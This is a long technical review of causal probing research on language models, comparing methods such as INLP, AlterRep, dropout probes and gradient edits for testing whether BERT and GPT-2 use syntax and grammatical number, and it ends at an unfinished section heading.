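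In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". The test sentences used such phrases to describe indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", or subjects. With indirect objects, the translation models got 47.0% of sentences exactly right and the parsing models 55.3%. Both got almost none right when the phrase described a subject. Kumon and Yanaka also searched each model for a subnetwork, a subset of its weights that does better when the rest are switched off. For indirect objects, the subnetworks scored 91.4% in translation and 91.2% in parsing.

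Scrubbing all information about phrase boundaries brought the subnetworks' accuracy close to zero, whereas removing it from BERT's last layer with INLP had seemed not to hurt BERT's predictions. The results don't conflict, because the subnetworks did a task that depends on sentence structure and lost the information at every layer. The scoring also makes the drop look larger, since one wrong word makes the whole answer wrong. Removing information about grammatical dependencies had a similar effect in parsing, but the translation subnetworks still got some answers right.

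Removing only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects did less harm, even though the test sentences depended on those phrases. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetworks partly rely on a method that doesn't use syntax. Alternatively, the subnetworks may have recovered the missing information from the phrase boundaries that this narrower edit left in place.

When the phrase described a subject, removing information about phrases attached to direct objects considerably improved accuracy, especially in parsing. General damage would be unlikely to do that. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the subnetworks had come to rely too heavily on the pattern in the training data.

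The researchers checked for leftover information by training linear probes on the encoder's last layer. They scored each probe by the share of test sentences in which it labeled every word correctly. The score was 0% in nearly every case and 9.7% at most. This check is lenient, because a probe could label most words correctly and still score 0%, and it would not detect nonlinear traces.

A second check tested whether scrubbing had spared information unrelated to syntax. A linear classifier read the encoder's last layer in the translation models and translated each content word separately, which requires no grammar. It got every content word right in this share of sentences:

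| Network | No edit | Phrase boundaries removed | Dependencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 90.1% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| Subnetwork for indirect objects | 87.9% | 83.8% | 89.3% |
| Subnetwork for subjects | 88.0% | 81.2% | 88.2% |

The largest drop was 6.8 points, so the encoder still held most of what the model needed to translate individual words. The loss of whole-sentence accuracy therefore can't be due to the encoder losing the words. The check did not cover the decoder, which Kumon and Yanaka also scrubbed, so damage there could still account for part of the loss.

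## Sentence structure in a question-answering model

In 2021, edits to the sentence structure encoded in BERT's vectors changed the predictions of the pretrained model but not the answers of a version fine-tuned for question answering. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a vector may encode sentence structure twice, with the probe reading one copy and the model using the other. Editing only the probe's copy would then leave the answers unchanged. An edit can also leave a model's output unchanged because later layers rebuild what it removed.

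### Editing a parse through a probe

"The girl saw the boy with the telescope" has two parses, or grammatical structures. Either the boy has the telescope, or the girl is looking through it. A parse can be drawn as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. If "with the telescope" describes the boy, "telescope" is two links from "boy" and three from "saw". If the phrase describes the seeing, these distances are swapped.

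Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, trained distance probes to predict the number of links between any two words from their vectors. They also trained depth probes, which predict how far each word is from the top of the tree. To change the parse, they edited the vectors by gradient descent:

1. Run the sentence up to a chosen layer and take its vectors.
2. Calculate the probe's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the parse they want.
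3. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each number in the vectors changed slightly.
4. Move each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat until the loss stops improving, then run the remaining layers on the edited vectors.

Unlike projection, this also works with nonlinear probes.

Tucker and colleagues tested the edits in pretrained BERT on sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing verb is "were" if the boy and the dog were both falling and "was" if only the dog was. When they edited any layer from 4 to 21 through a nonlinear distance probe, BERT gave plural verbs a higher probability if the edit was towards the plural parse than if it was towards the singular one. Edits through the depth probe had no consistent effect.

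The question-answering model picks out the words in a text that answer a question. Its answer to "Who had the telescope?" should depend on how the text is parsed, but the choice of layer to edit affected the answer more than the choice of parse did. The probe still found the intended parse in the edited vectors. Tucker and colleagues took these results as a sign that the model may not use the syntax their probes detected, though they said the results couldn't prove it.

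### How two copies produce a false negative

Let s be 1 if the boy has the telescope and −1 if the girl has it, and suppose the vector is h = (s, s). The model uses only the first entry, and its margin for "the boy" over "the girl" is 2h₁. A linear probe computes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. The probe is perfectly accurate whenever its two weights add up to 1, so its accuracy doesn't show which entry the probe reads.

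Start from h = (1, 1), where the margin is 2, and edit by gradient descent until the probe's output is −1:

| Probe weights | Edited vector | Probe's output | Model's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | (0.76, −1.20) | −1 | 1.51 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 |

Each entry changes in proportion to its weight, so an entry with zero weight never changes. All three edits fully change what the probe reads, but only the third changes the model's answer. A researcher who used either of the other two probes would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use syntax.

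Jiang (2026) uses the same kind of vector in *Refit the Probe* to point out that removal can fail in the same way. Projecting out the direction (0, 1) leaves the first entry intact, so a new probe can read it. Mean projection would avoid the problem here, because the class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and removing the direction between them erases both copies of the feature.

Jiang found many such false negatives in small four-layer models, including transformers and several other designs. The tasks included tracking whether the number of 1s so far in a string of bits was odd and tracking the result of a series of permutations. Removing one probe direction lowered accuracy on these tasks by at most 4.9%. Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 of the vector's 128 dimensions. In nine of ten combinations of task and model, this eliminated between 78% and 98% of the model's accuracy above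 chance, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated less than 4%.

One training run was an exception. After INLP removed 23 directions, a new probe performed at chance, but the model lost no accuracy. So even thorough linear removal can give a null result, although the model might still have used a nonlinear trace of the feature.

### Do the two halves of a vector overlap?

To check whether BERT's vectors contain duplicate information, Tucker and colleagues split each 768-number vector from layer 4 into its first and last 384 numbers. They then estimated how much knowing each half reduces uncertainty about the word's depth in the parse tree. This quantity is called mutual information, and they measured it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

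| Model | First half | Second half | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Natural language inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Either half of the question-answering model's vectors contains nearly all the information about depth that the whole vectors contain. The whole vectors hold an estimated 2.8 nats, but they would hold 5.5 nats if the information in the two halves were entirely separate.

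These figures come from an estimator called MINE, which trains a neural network to distinguish real pairs of vector and depth from mismatched ones. Its result is meant as a lower bound on the true information, so if the network missed some of the information in the whole vector, the halves would seem to overlap more than they do. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, found that estimators of this type fail basic consistency checks, including additivity, which requires the estimates for independent parts to add up to the estimate for the whole. They also proved that under some conditions MINE's variance can grow exponentially with the true information.

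Another limit matters less because it is far above every value in the table. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound on mutual information guaranteed to hold for every distribution cannot reliably exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats when estimated from N samples. With 5,000 samples, that is about 22 nats.

The halves probably do overlap anyway. If they didn't overlap at all, depth would need to have 5.5 nats of uncertainty, equivalent to 245 equally likely depths, which is far more than English sentences have. If anything, the estimates look too high, since even 2.8 nats corresponds to about 16 equally likely depths, more than most sentences have.

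However, overlap between halves does not show that the probe and the model read different copies, as the explanation requires. Many easily decodable properties would probably pass the same test. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that vectors from embedding models built on large language models could be cut to about 128 numbers, under 4% of their length, with negligible loss on classification tasks. To show that duplicates caused the 2021 result, Tucker and colleagues had to find an edit that changed the copy the model reads.

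### Dropout probes

They did this by adding dropout to the probe's input. During training, a dropout layer sets a share α of the input numbers to zero, chosen at random for each batch. A probe that reads only one copy fails whenever dropout hides that copy, so training favours probes that read both.

For a linear probe with a squared-error loss, the effect can be calculated. If the numbers that remain are scaled up to compensate for the hidden ones, dropout adds a penalty to the average loss of

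α/(1 − α) × (w₁²h₁² + w₂²h₂²)

In the two-copy example with α = 0.4, the penalty is 0.67 for weights of (0, 1) and 0.33 for (0.5, 0.5). Training therefore moves the probe towards equal weights, which gave the successful edit in the table.

Tucker and colleagues trained nonlinear probes at every layer of four versions of BERT-base, with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, and switched dropout off while editing. The results were:

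| Model | Test sentence | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT | "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall." | Distance probes worked, depth probes had little or no effect | Both worked, with larger effects |
| Question answering | "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" | Distance probes had a small effect, depth probes gave noisy results | Both had much larger and more stable effects |
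| Question answering | "I saw the women and the men who were tall. Who was tall?" | Smaller than with dropout | Present, but smaller than for the previous sentence type |
| Question answering | "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" | Smaller than with dropout | Present, but again smaller |
| Two inference models | Does "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" entail that the keys are green? | No shift above 1% | No shift above 1% |

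At layer 2 of the question-answering model, interventions using distance probes trained without dropout shifted the answer's probability by at most 2%, while those using probes with a dropout rate of 0.5 shifted it by roughly 20%. Effects generally grew as the dropout rate rose from 0.1 to 0.4. Dropout made the probes slightly worse at parsing, so better probe accuracy can't explain the larger effects.

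This experiment used a smaller BERT than the 2021 one and trained its probes for up to 100 rounds instead of 30. The small effect of ordinary distance probes shrank when Tucker and colleagues went back to 30 rounds, so insufficient training may account for part of the original null result.

The inference models are harder to interpret because both predicted entailment for every sentence in the test, with or without edits. By the margin rule, an edit can shift the scores a lot without visibly changing a probability that is already close to 1.

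### Giving the model the correct parse

Tucker and colleagues also tried to improve the question-answering model by editing its vectors towards the correct parse. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green", "was" shows that the cabinet was green, whereas "were" would show that the keys were green. They wrote 288 such prompts, each followed by "What was green?" or a similar question, and edited the vectors at layer 4. The edits improved the answers, and dropout usually increased the gain. At the highest dropout rates, though, pushing the probe's loss very low made the answers worse, perhaps because the edited vectors no longer resembled natural ones.

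The additional gain from dropout looks small. On a validation set, the best score after edits at layer 4 was 62.5% exactly right answers without dropout and 65.6% with it. Scores differ by multiples of about 1.6 points, which is consistent with 64 prompts, so this difference would be two answers.

The same method didn't help the inference models on sentences such as "The doctor near the actor danced", which doesn't imply that the actor danced. One model was already right 99% of the time, so a correct parse could hardly have improved it. Editing towards a wrong parse would have been a better test.

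### Does a dropout probe edit other features too?

A probe that uses every copy of the syntax may also use features that merely correlate with syntax. Kumar and colleagues proved that ordinary probes can do this, and dropout makes it more likely. Suppose the first entry of a vector is s, as before, and the second is a feature that matches s in 80% of sentences. Without dropout, the best linear probe has weights of 1 and 0, so it ignores the second feature. With dropout at α = 0.4, the best weights are about 0.54 and 0.17.

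An edit that reverses this probe's output on the vector (1, 1) lowers the second feature from 1 to 0.27. If the model used only that feature, its answer would shift in the predicted direction even though it did not use syntax. That feature could be how close two words are in the sentence, because words that are close in the parse tree also tend to be close in the text.

Two results count against the idea that the edits just damaged the model in general. Edits towards opposite parses moved the answers in opposite directions, and edits towards the correct parse improved them. But the edits could have had both effects by changing a feature correlated with the parse, and these results can't rule that out.

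Tucker and colleagues compared probes at the same final loss, but their edits may still have moved the vectors by different distances. In the two-copy example, the edit with equal weights moves the vector 2.83 units, compared with 2 for the edit that changes one entry. Some of the larger effect could therefore come from larger edits. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) recommends limiting the size of gradient edits and checking how much damage they do. Canby and colleagues later scored such edits on completeness and selectivity.

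In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) applied dropout probes to GPT-2. "Even though the band left the party" might continue with "went on", which makes the party the subject of a new clause. Editing layer 2 of GPT-2 Small towards that parse made such endings about eight times as likely. As a partial control, they also tested endings that fit both parses or neither, but those results were harder to interpret. Only one of their three probe designs produced the expected effects, which they described as small in absolute terms.

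Using the model's own output to choose the edit avoids the mismatch between probe and model. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) change a vector in the direction that most increases the margin of one word over another, such as "are" over "is". This is useful for controlling a model, but because the edit is chosen to change the output, a changed answer is no evidence that the model normally uses grammatical number.

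Such a search can also find hidden pathways. Liu and Chen tested models with planted pathways that took neurons outside their normal range. When they optimised edits to change these models' output on a pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the successful edits relied mainly on the planted pathways. When they barred the search from the directions that normally carry grammatical number in an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successful edits to subject–verb agreement depended on out-of-range activity. Edits through a syntax probe are less prone to this problem because they are optimised to change the probe's output, not the model's.

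### Redundancy in larger models

Later work has found redundancy in larger models, but mostly for properties other than sentence structure. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters on the odd-or-even task. Removing 256 of the 768 dimensions reduced their accuracy above chance by 89% and 71%, compared with less than 3% for random directions. But across this task and a bracket-counting task, INLP reduced new probes to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. The property was much more redundant in these models than in the small ones with 128-number vectors.

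*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on maths problems in eleven languages. The researchers removed up to ten directions that separated the languages' average vectors. In three models, this cut the original probe's accuracy at identifying the language to 24–36% at the layers they singled out. New probes trained on the edited vectors were still more than 99.7% accurate. Information about which language a text is in may be unusually redundant, since nearly every word reveals it. The researchers note that this test doesn't show whether the model uses the information that remains.

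A model can also use several copies at once. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons that largely determined a prediction. With all other neurons in their layers switched off, except some that are always active, the KL divergence from the original prediction was 0.06. Also switching off any one of the six left it between 0.06 and 0.07, but switching off all six raised it to 4.56. Editing just one of these neurons would therefore seem to have no effect, even though the model uses it. But in another group, which copies text from the prompt, switching off a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

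## Subject–verb agreement: edit quality compared with task accuracy

An edit can leave a model's answers unchanged because the model doesn't depend on the property, or because the edit missed the copy that the model uses. Measuring how well the edit worked before looking at the answers helps distinguish these cases. Canby and colleagues proposed three scores for this and used them to compare six editing methods on subject–verb agreement. Edits with better scores generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. But the scores come from probes applied to vectors unlike those they were trained on, which is a particular problem for removal.

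### The sentences and the two properties

The task is subject–verb agreement, as in the earlier example "The boy with the keys opens the door", and the property to edit is the grammatical number of the subject, "boy".

Canby and colleagues also track the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb when that noun is in a prepositional phrase, as "keys" is here. Such a noun is a distractor, because a system that ignored grammar might make the verb agree with it. A good edit should change what the vector encodes about "boy" without changing what it encodes about "keys".

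The sentences come from a collection of more than a million that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg took from Wikipedia in 2016. Canby and colleagues kept those whose verb has both forms in BERT's vocabulary. They used 40% of these to train the probes that guide the edits, another 40% to train the validation probes, and the remaining 20%, about 305,000 sentences, for testing. All the probes read the vector at the hidden verb's position, and the edits change only that vector. About one test sentence in six has a distractor.

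At BERT's last layer, the validation probes identified the grammatical number of the subject with 99.4% accuracy and that of the distractor with 88.4%. Always answering "singular" would be right for 69.8% of subjects and 81.5% of distractors. The distractor probe beats that baseline by only about 7 points, so it is a weak test for side effects.

### How the scores work

A validation probe assigns a probability to each value of a property. The scores use total variation distance, written δ, to compare these probabilities with the ones a perfect edit would produce. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, δ is the difference between the probe's probability of "plural" and the probability a perfect edit would produce.

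Completeness measures how close the edit came to its goal. After a perfect counterfactual edit, the probe should give the new value a probability of 1, so

completeness = 1 − δ(probe's output, new value for certain)

After a perfect removal, the probe should give all k values the same probability, so

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × δ(probe's output, equal probabilities)

The factor k/(k − 1) scales the score to the full range from 0 to 1. With two values, the factor is 2, because an output can be at most 0.5 from an even split.

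Selectivity measures how little the edit moved the probe for the other property:

selectivity = 1 − δ(output after, output before)/m

where m is the largest change possible from the probe's original output. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2CS/(C + S), where C is completeness and S is selectivity.

Suppose that after a removal, the subject probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.8. This is 0.3 from an even split, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Suppose also that the distractor's probability of being plural has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. This is a change of 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67. Reliability is then 2 × 0.4 × 0.67/(0.4 + 0.67) = 0.5.

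Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low when either one is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but usually a completeness near 0, which puts its reliability near 0. An ordinary average would give it about 0.5.

If the edit in the example had been meant to make a singular subject plural, the same vector would have scored 0.8 for completeness and 0.73 for reliability. A counterfactual edit only has to push the probe's output far enough towards the new value, whereas a removal has to stop at the midpoint. Both kinds of edit are scored from 0 to 1, but a given score isn't equally hard to reach for both.

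### The six methods

Two of the methods remove the property. INLP projects out the directions of a series of linear probes, as in the experiments on parts of speech. RLACE (Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure) chooses all r directions together by training a probe and a projection against each other. The probe is trained to predict grammatical number from the projected vectors, and the projection is trained to remove the r directions that maximize the probe's loss. If training converges, even the best linear probe should do little better than guessing.

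AlterRep is a counterfactual edit that builds on INLP. Ravfogel and colleagues developed it in their work on relative clauses. It takes the vector that INLP would leave, h_N, and adds back a part along each of INLP's directions, with the sign that matches the desired value. If positive scores mean singular, the edit towards plural is

h′ = h_N − α Σ |w·h| w

where the sum runs over INLP's directions, each scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. These directions are at right angles to one another and to h_N, so the score of each INLP probe becomes −α|w·h|. This is negative whatever the score was before, provided it wasn't zero. AlterRep therefore guarantees that every one of INLP's probes, leaving aside their constants, reads the vector as plural.

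In the earlier example with w = (0.6, 0.8), AlterRep with α = 1 turns the singular vector (2, 1) into its mirror image. With α = 0.1 it gives (0.68, −0.76), which is barely on the plural side. Hao and Linzen used a slightly different edit that reverses the vector along every direction. If the vector's component along one direction already pointed to plural in a singular sentence, their edit would switch it to singular, while AlterRep would keep it plural.

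The other three methods are gradient attacks, which researchers originally developed to make classifiers give wrong answers. Each starts from an MLP probe for subject number and changes the vector to lower the probe's loss for the opposite number, without moving any entry by more than a limit ε:

- FGSM (Fast Gradient Sign Method) takes one step and moves every entry by exactly ε, in whichever direction lowers the loss.
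- PGD (Projected Gradient Descent) takes 40 smaller steps and brings any entry that strays too far back within the limit.
- AutoAttack combines several attacks, including a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

Tucker and colleagues' edits to sentence structure also followed the gradient, but they changed each entry in proportion to its effect on the probe. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient. If a probe computes h₁ + 0.01h₂, FGSM changes both entries by the same amount, although changing h₂ barely affects the probe. If h₂ holds information about the distractor, the edit disturbs that information for almost no gain.

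### Scores for BERT

Each method has a setting that controls its strength. Canby and colleagues tried a range of values, and the table gives the scores for the most reliable one in BERT's last layer. These scores come from an earlier version of their paper, which covers only BERT.

| Method | Type of edit | Best setting | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | α = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
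| FGSM | Nonlinear, counterfactual | ε = 0.112 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, counterfactual | ε = 0.112 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, counterfactual | ε = 0.112 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removal | 8 directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removal | 33 directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well on both counts without a trade-off. Stronger settings generally made an edit more complete and less selective.

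The most surprising contrast is between INLP and AlterRep, which use the same linear probes but score 0.33 and 1.00 for completeness. If α means the same here as in Ravfogel and colleagues' definition, the two edits are nearly identical, since with α = 0.1 each vector keeps only a tenth of its usual extent along INLP's directions. It would be surprising if so small a step moved a probe's prediction from partly uncertain to completely certain. But the step may have been bigger than α suggests, because the formula in Canby and colleagues' appendix multiplies by the whole vector h where the original definition has w. This could be a misprint, but it leaves the size of the edit uncertain.

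RLACE's best setting is also odd. For a property with two values, the theorem behind LEACE implies that removing one well-chosen direction is enough to defeat linear probes, so removing 33 should bring no further benefit. Canby and colleagues describe RLACE's scores as noisy when r is high, and the best of many noisy scores can occur at almost any setting.

The gradient attacks were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE came last in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode task-relevant properties nonlinearly in its early and middle layers and more linearly towards the end, where the prediction head must use them.

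Canby and colleagues changed their conclusion about linear methods in the version they published in December 2025, which reports that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable than linear ones. AlterRep's clear lead in BERT's last layer is therefore not a good reason to prefer linear edits in general. Both versions report a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, and a link between better scores and larger effects on the model. Only the earlier abstract lists the poor reliability of removal among the main findings.

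### What a low completeness score means for removal

For INLP, a completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 0.83 on average. The score measures how confident the probe is, regardless of whether it is right, so this does not necessarily mean that most of the information survived.

The completeness score can be well below 1 even when the probe can no longer distinguish singular from plural. Suppose the probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.83 for every edited vector. Its accuracy is then 69.8%, the majority rate, but completeness is only about 0.33. A linear probe gives the same output for every vector once an edit removes the probe's own direction, and completeness is then below 1 unless the probe's constant term is zero.

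Canby and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect the probe to default to how common each value is, because it never trains on edited vectors. But it does train on data in which most subjects are singular. If it defaulted to that share after a perfect removal, it would give "singular" a probability of 0.698, and completeness would be 0.60. This alone can't explain INLP's score, which is lower, but it means that 1 may be an unrealistic target.

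Completeness also depends on how steep the probe is. Suppose a probe gives an edited vector a score of 1 in favour of plural, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. Completeness is then 0.54 if the edit was a removal and 0.73 if it was a counterfactual edit towards plural. If a steeper probe gives the same vector a score of 3, the probability is 0.95, and completeness becomes 0.09 for the removal and 0.95 for the counterfactual edit. A steeper probe therefore makes counterfactual edits look better and removals look worse, which could explain part of the gap between AlterRep and INLP.

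Canby and colleagues offer a related explanation. Every English subject is singular or plural, so the validation probe was trained on natural vectors that resemble the result of a counterfactual edit, but on none that lack number information. They conclude that the low scores probably come more from the idea of removing a property than from any fault in INLP or RLACE.

This is a reasonable worry about removal, but it also weakens the score. If the probe's output on such vectors is unreliable, a low score isn't evidence that the removal failed. When the analysis was repeated with linear validation probes in place of MLPs, INLP and RLACE came out more complete and less selective, and the ranking of the methods at each layer stayed much the same. That rules out a fluke of one probe design, but the linear probes weren't trained on vectors without number either.

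It would also help to measure the frozen validation probe's accuracy on the edited vectors, to tell whether its confident predictions still carry information about the feature. Training a new probe on the edited vectors, as in amnesic probing, would show whether any readable information remains. Canby and colleagues object that the rest of the model can't retrain, so what a new probe could learn doesn't affect it. This is a good reason not to rely on a new probe alone. But if even a new probe fails, the frozen one's confidence can't be due to surviving information of the kind that such a probe can read.

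### Can the probes judge the other edits?

Counterfactual edits raise a different problem, because a gradient attack designed to mislead one classifier often misleads another trained on similar data. The validation probes are trained on separate sentences, but the vectors come from the same layer of the same model, and in the main results both sets of probes are MLPs. An attack could therefore mislead both without adding anything to the vector that BERT's prediction head would process as a plural subject. Completeness would then be high even though the predicted verb might not change.

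The selectivity score is also hard to interpret. In a hypothetical case, the distractor's probe gives the correct value a probability of 0.9 in every sentence, and an edit then destroys all information about the distractor. If the probe now gives singular a probability of 0.815 in every sentence, selectivity is 0.91 for singular distractors and 0.21 for plural ones, or 0.78 on average over all sentences. INLP and RLACE also score 0.78, so their scores don't establish that they spared the distractor.

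If the probe in the example gave an even split, selectivity would be 0.56. The gradient attacks scored at most 0.40, which is lower than total destruction would score in either case. They must often have pushed the probe's output for the distractor well past the midpoint, to the wrong grammatical number. Subjects and distractors tend to have the same number in the attacked probes' training data, so an attack on the subject's number could easily change the distractor's too.

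Selectivity here also covers only one property, so an edit could erase the sentence's tense or topic and still score 1. This may not matter much for subject–verb agreement, because the correct verb form doesn't depend on either.

Grant and colleagues explain why no probe can determine whether an unusual vector is a problem. In one of their examples, the later layers respond only to which side of a boundary a vector is on. Pushing the vector far beyond its normal range is then harmless, but a validation probe can't show this because it doesn't contain the later layers.

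Liu and Chen test those layers directly. They record the range of values that each later neuron takes in ordinary runs that end in the same answer. Then they repeat the edited run, force every neuron back into its range and measure how much of the margin disappears. They tested standard edits to subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, including shifts of up to five times the normal distance along the average difference between singular and plural vectors. Of the successful edits, 0.0% lost more than a typical margin. The test can miss unusual combinations of normal values, as their planted pathways showed, but it gives no sign that such edits work by overshooting along the number direction.

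### How the scores relate to task accuracy

When AlterRep was applied to BERT's last layer, task accuracy fell by close to 100 percentage points for most intervention strengths, so BERT chose the wrong verb form in nearly every sentence. General damage to the model does not explain such a consistent reversal well.

The gradient attacks reduced task accuracy as much as AlterRep did, but only at values of ε above the most reliable one. At those values, completeness was almost perfect, but selectivity had fallen further. Raising ε past its most reliable value therefore made the edits less reliable while increasing the loss of task accuracy.

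The pattern was least clear for INLP and RLACE. INLP's effect on accuracy grew with its reliability, while RLACE's stayed about the same even when its completeness and reliability differed. Neither method could match AlterRep's effect, because perfectly removing a feature lowers a model's accuracy far less than perfectly reversing it.

Across methods, edits with higher reliability generally had larger effects, which Canby and colleagues attribute mostly to completeness. Task accuracy can't be used to confirm the selectivity part of the score, because an edit that also damages the distractor, or anything else that affects the choice of verb, may lower accuracy more than a selective one.

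The results for the gradient attacks also fit the concern that edits can fool the probe. At ε = 0.112, FGSM had already moved the validation probe 89% of the way to the opposite grammatical number, but its effect on BERT's answers had not yet peaked. Changing the prediction head's output evidently took a larger perturbation than changing the probe's.

### Does a larger effect show that an edit is better?

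Canby and colleagues take the link between reliability and change in task accuracy as support for their scores. The link supports the scores only if BERT uses the number of the subject. If BERT ignored it, a perfect edit would have no effect, and the edits with the largest effects would be those that damaged something else. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this condition and say they do not claim that BERT necessarily uses the property.

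It would be circular to use AlterRep's large effect to show that it is a good edit, and then use the quality of the edit to show that BERT uses number. At least one of these claims needs separate support.

BERT's ordinary behaviour on this task shows that it uses something that tracks the subject's number separately from the nearest noun's. The subject and the distractor differ in number in about 15,000 of the 305,000 test sentences, and BERT made about 4,200 mistakes in the whole test set. Even if every mistake fell on one of those 15,000 sentences, BERT still made the verb agree with the subject in roughly 72% of them.

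The position of the edit strengthens the argument because the prediction head receives only the last-layer vector at the hidden verb, so that vector must contain whatever tracks the subject's number. The head is in effect a probe for subject number, with an accuracy of 98.62%. This doesn't prove that it uses the same directions as a trained probe, but AlterRep's effect is strong evidence that the directions overlap.

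For subject–verb agreement in the last layer, it is fairly safe to infer from a large effect that the edit was good. This is much less safe when the task doesn't so plainly require the property, or when the edit is in an earlier layer. The reverse inference can also fail. In Rozanova and colleagues' experiment on entailment, removing two properties that the task required left accuracy unchanged.

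### Where BERT uses subject number

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, had already used the same collection of sentences to find out which vectors BERT relies on. They removed number with INLP from one layer at a time, either at the subject or at the hidden verb, and let BERT finish the computation. This lowered its accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

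| Layer | Number removed at the subject | Number removed at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most 1 point in any of these layers. Accuracy fell when the feature was removed at the subject in early layers or at the verb in late layers, as one would expect if information about grammatical number moves from the subject to the verb.

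At layer 8, removing number at the hidden verb lowered a linear probe's accuracy by 42 points but didn't change BERT's own accuracy. Removing it at the subject lowered BERT's accuracy by only 4 points. Hao and Linzen's edit of every position at the same layer, however, reversed most of BERT's answers. Either of the first two edits alone could have led a researcher who tested only this layer to conclude, wrongly, that BERT hardly uses subject number.

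The sentence's other words seem to carry the missing information. When Lasri and colleagues blocked attention from the hidden verb to the subject over a range of layers, accuracy fell by only about 10 points. When they blocked attention from every word to the subject, it fell by up to about 40 points. Blocking attention in a single layer had almost no effect. They conclude that most of the number information reaches the verb indirectly, through intermediate words, between layers 3 and 8.

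Canby and colleagues found that PGD and FGSM reached their best trade-off at layer 4, and suggest that nonlinear counterfactual edits in early layers may be the most effective approach overall. But they edited the hidden verb, and in Lasri and colleagues' experiment, removing number there at layer 4 lowered BERT's accuracy by 1 point. A counterfactual edit at that position might have as little effect, because later attention steps would still bring in the original number from other positions. The edit could then be highly reliable by the validation probes and still hardly affect the answer.

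### Separate directions for nouns and verbs

Word type can matter as well as position. Lasri and colleagues trained separate INLP probes on nouns, visible verbs and hidden verbs. In roughly the first six layers, the directions for nouns and visible verbs were nearly opposite, and in later layers they were mostly at right angles. In the early layers, a probe trained on verbs gave systematically wrong answers for nouns. One possible reason they mention is that some words, such as "hit", are singular as nouns and plural as verbs.

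The two encodings also function separately in BERT. Removing the noun directions from the hidden verb, or the verb directions from the subject, had almost no effect on its answers. These mismatched edits are also a stricter control than removing random directions. They remove directions that encode number somewhere in the model, so their minimal effect makes it less likely that the harm from the matched edits was due to general damage.

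A probe trained on nouns and verbs together was more misleading. It read number perfectly from all kinds of word, including the hidden verb. Its accuracy alone would have made it seem an excellent choice for an edit at either the subject or the hidden verb. But when Lasri and colleagues removed its directions, BERT's accuracy fell for the subject and barely changed for the hidden verb. The test of the directions trained on hidden verbs shows that BERT does use number at the hidden verb, so the small effect came from the choice of directions.

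Canby and colleagues' scores could also help here. A validation probe trained only on hidden verbs could show that removing the mixed probe's directions had left number readable at that position. The null result would then count as a failed edit rather than as evidence about BERT.

The two studies seem to disagree about INLP, however. In Lasri and colleagues' experiment, using INLP to remove 33 directions at the last layer lowered BERT's accuracy by 23 points, a large part of the roughly 29 points it could lose to a perfect removal on Canby and colleagues' test sentences. Yet Canby and colleagues gave INLP a completeness of at most about a third at its most reliable setting. The comparison is rough, because that setting removed only 8 directions and the two groups selected their sentences differently. Still, it adds to the suspicion that the completeness score understates how much INLP removes.

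### Editing a different property on the same task

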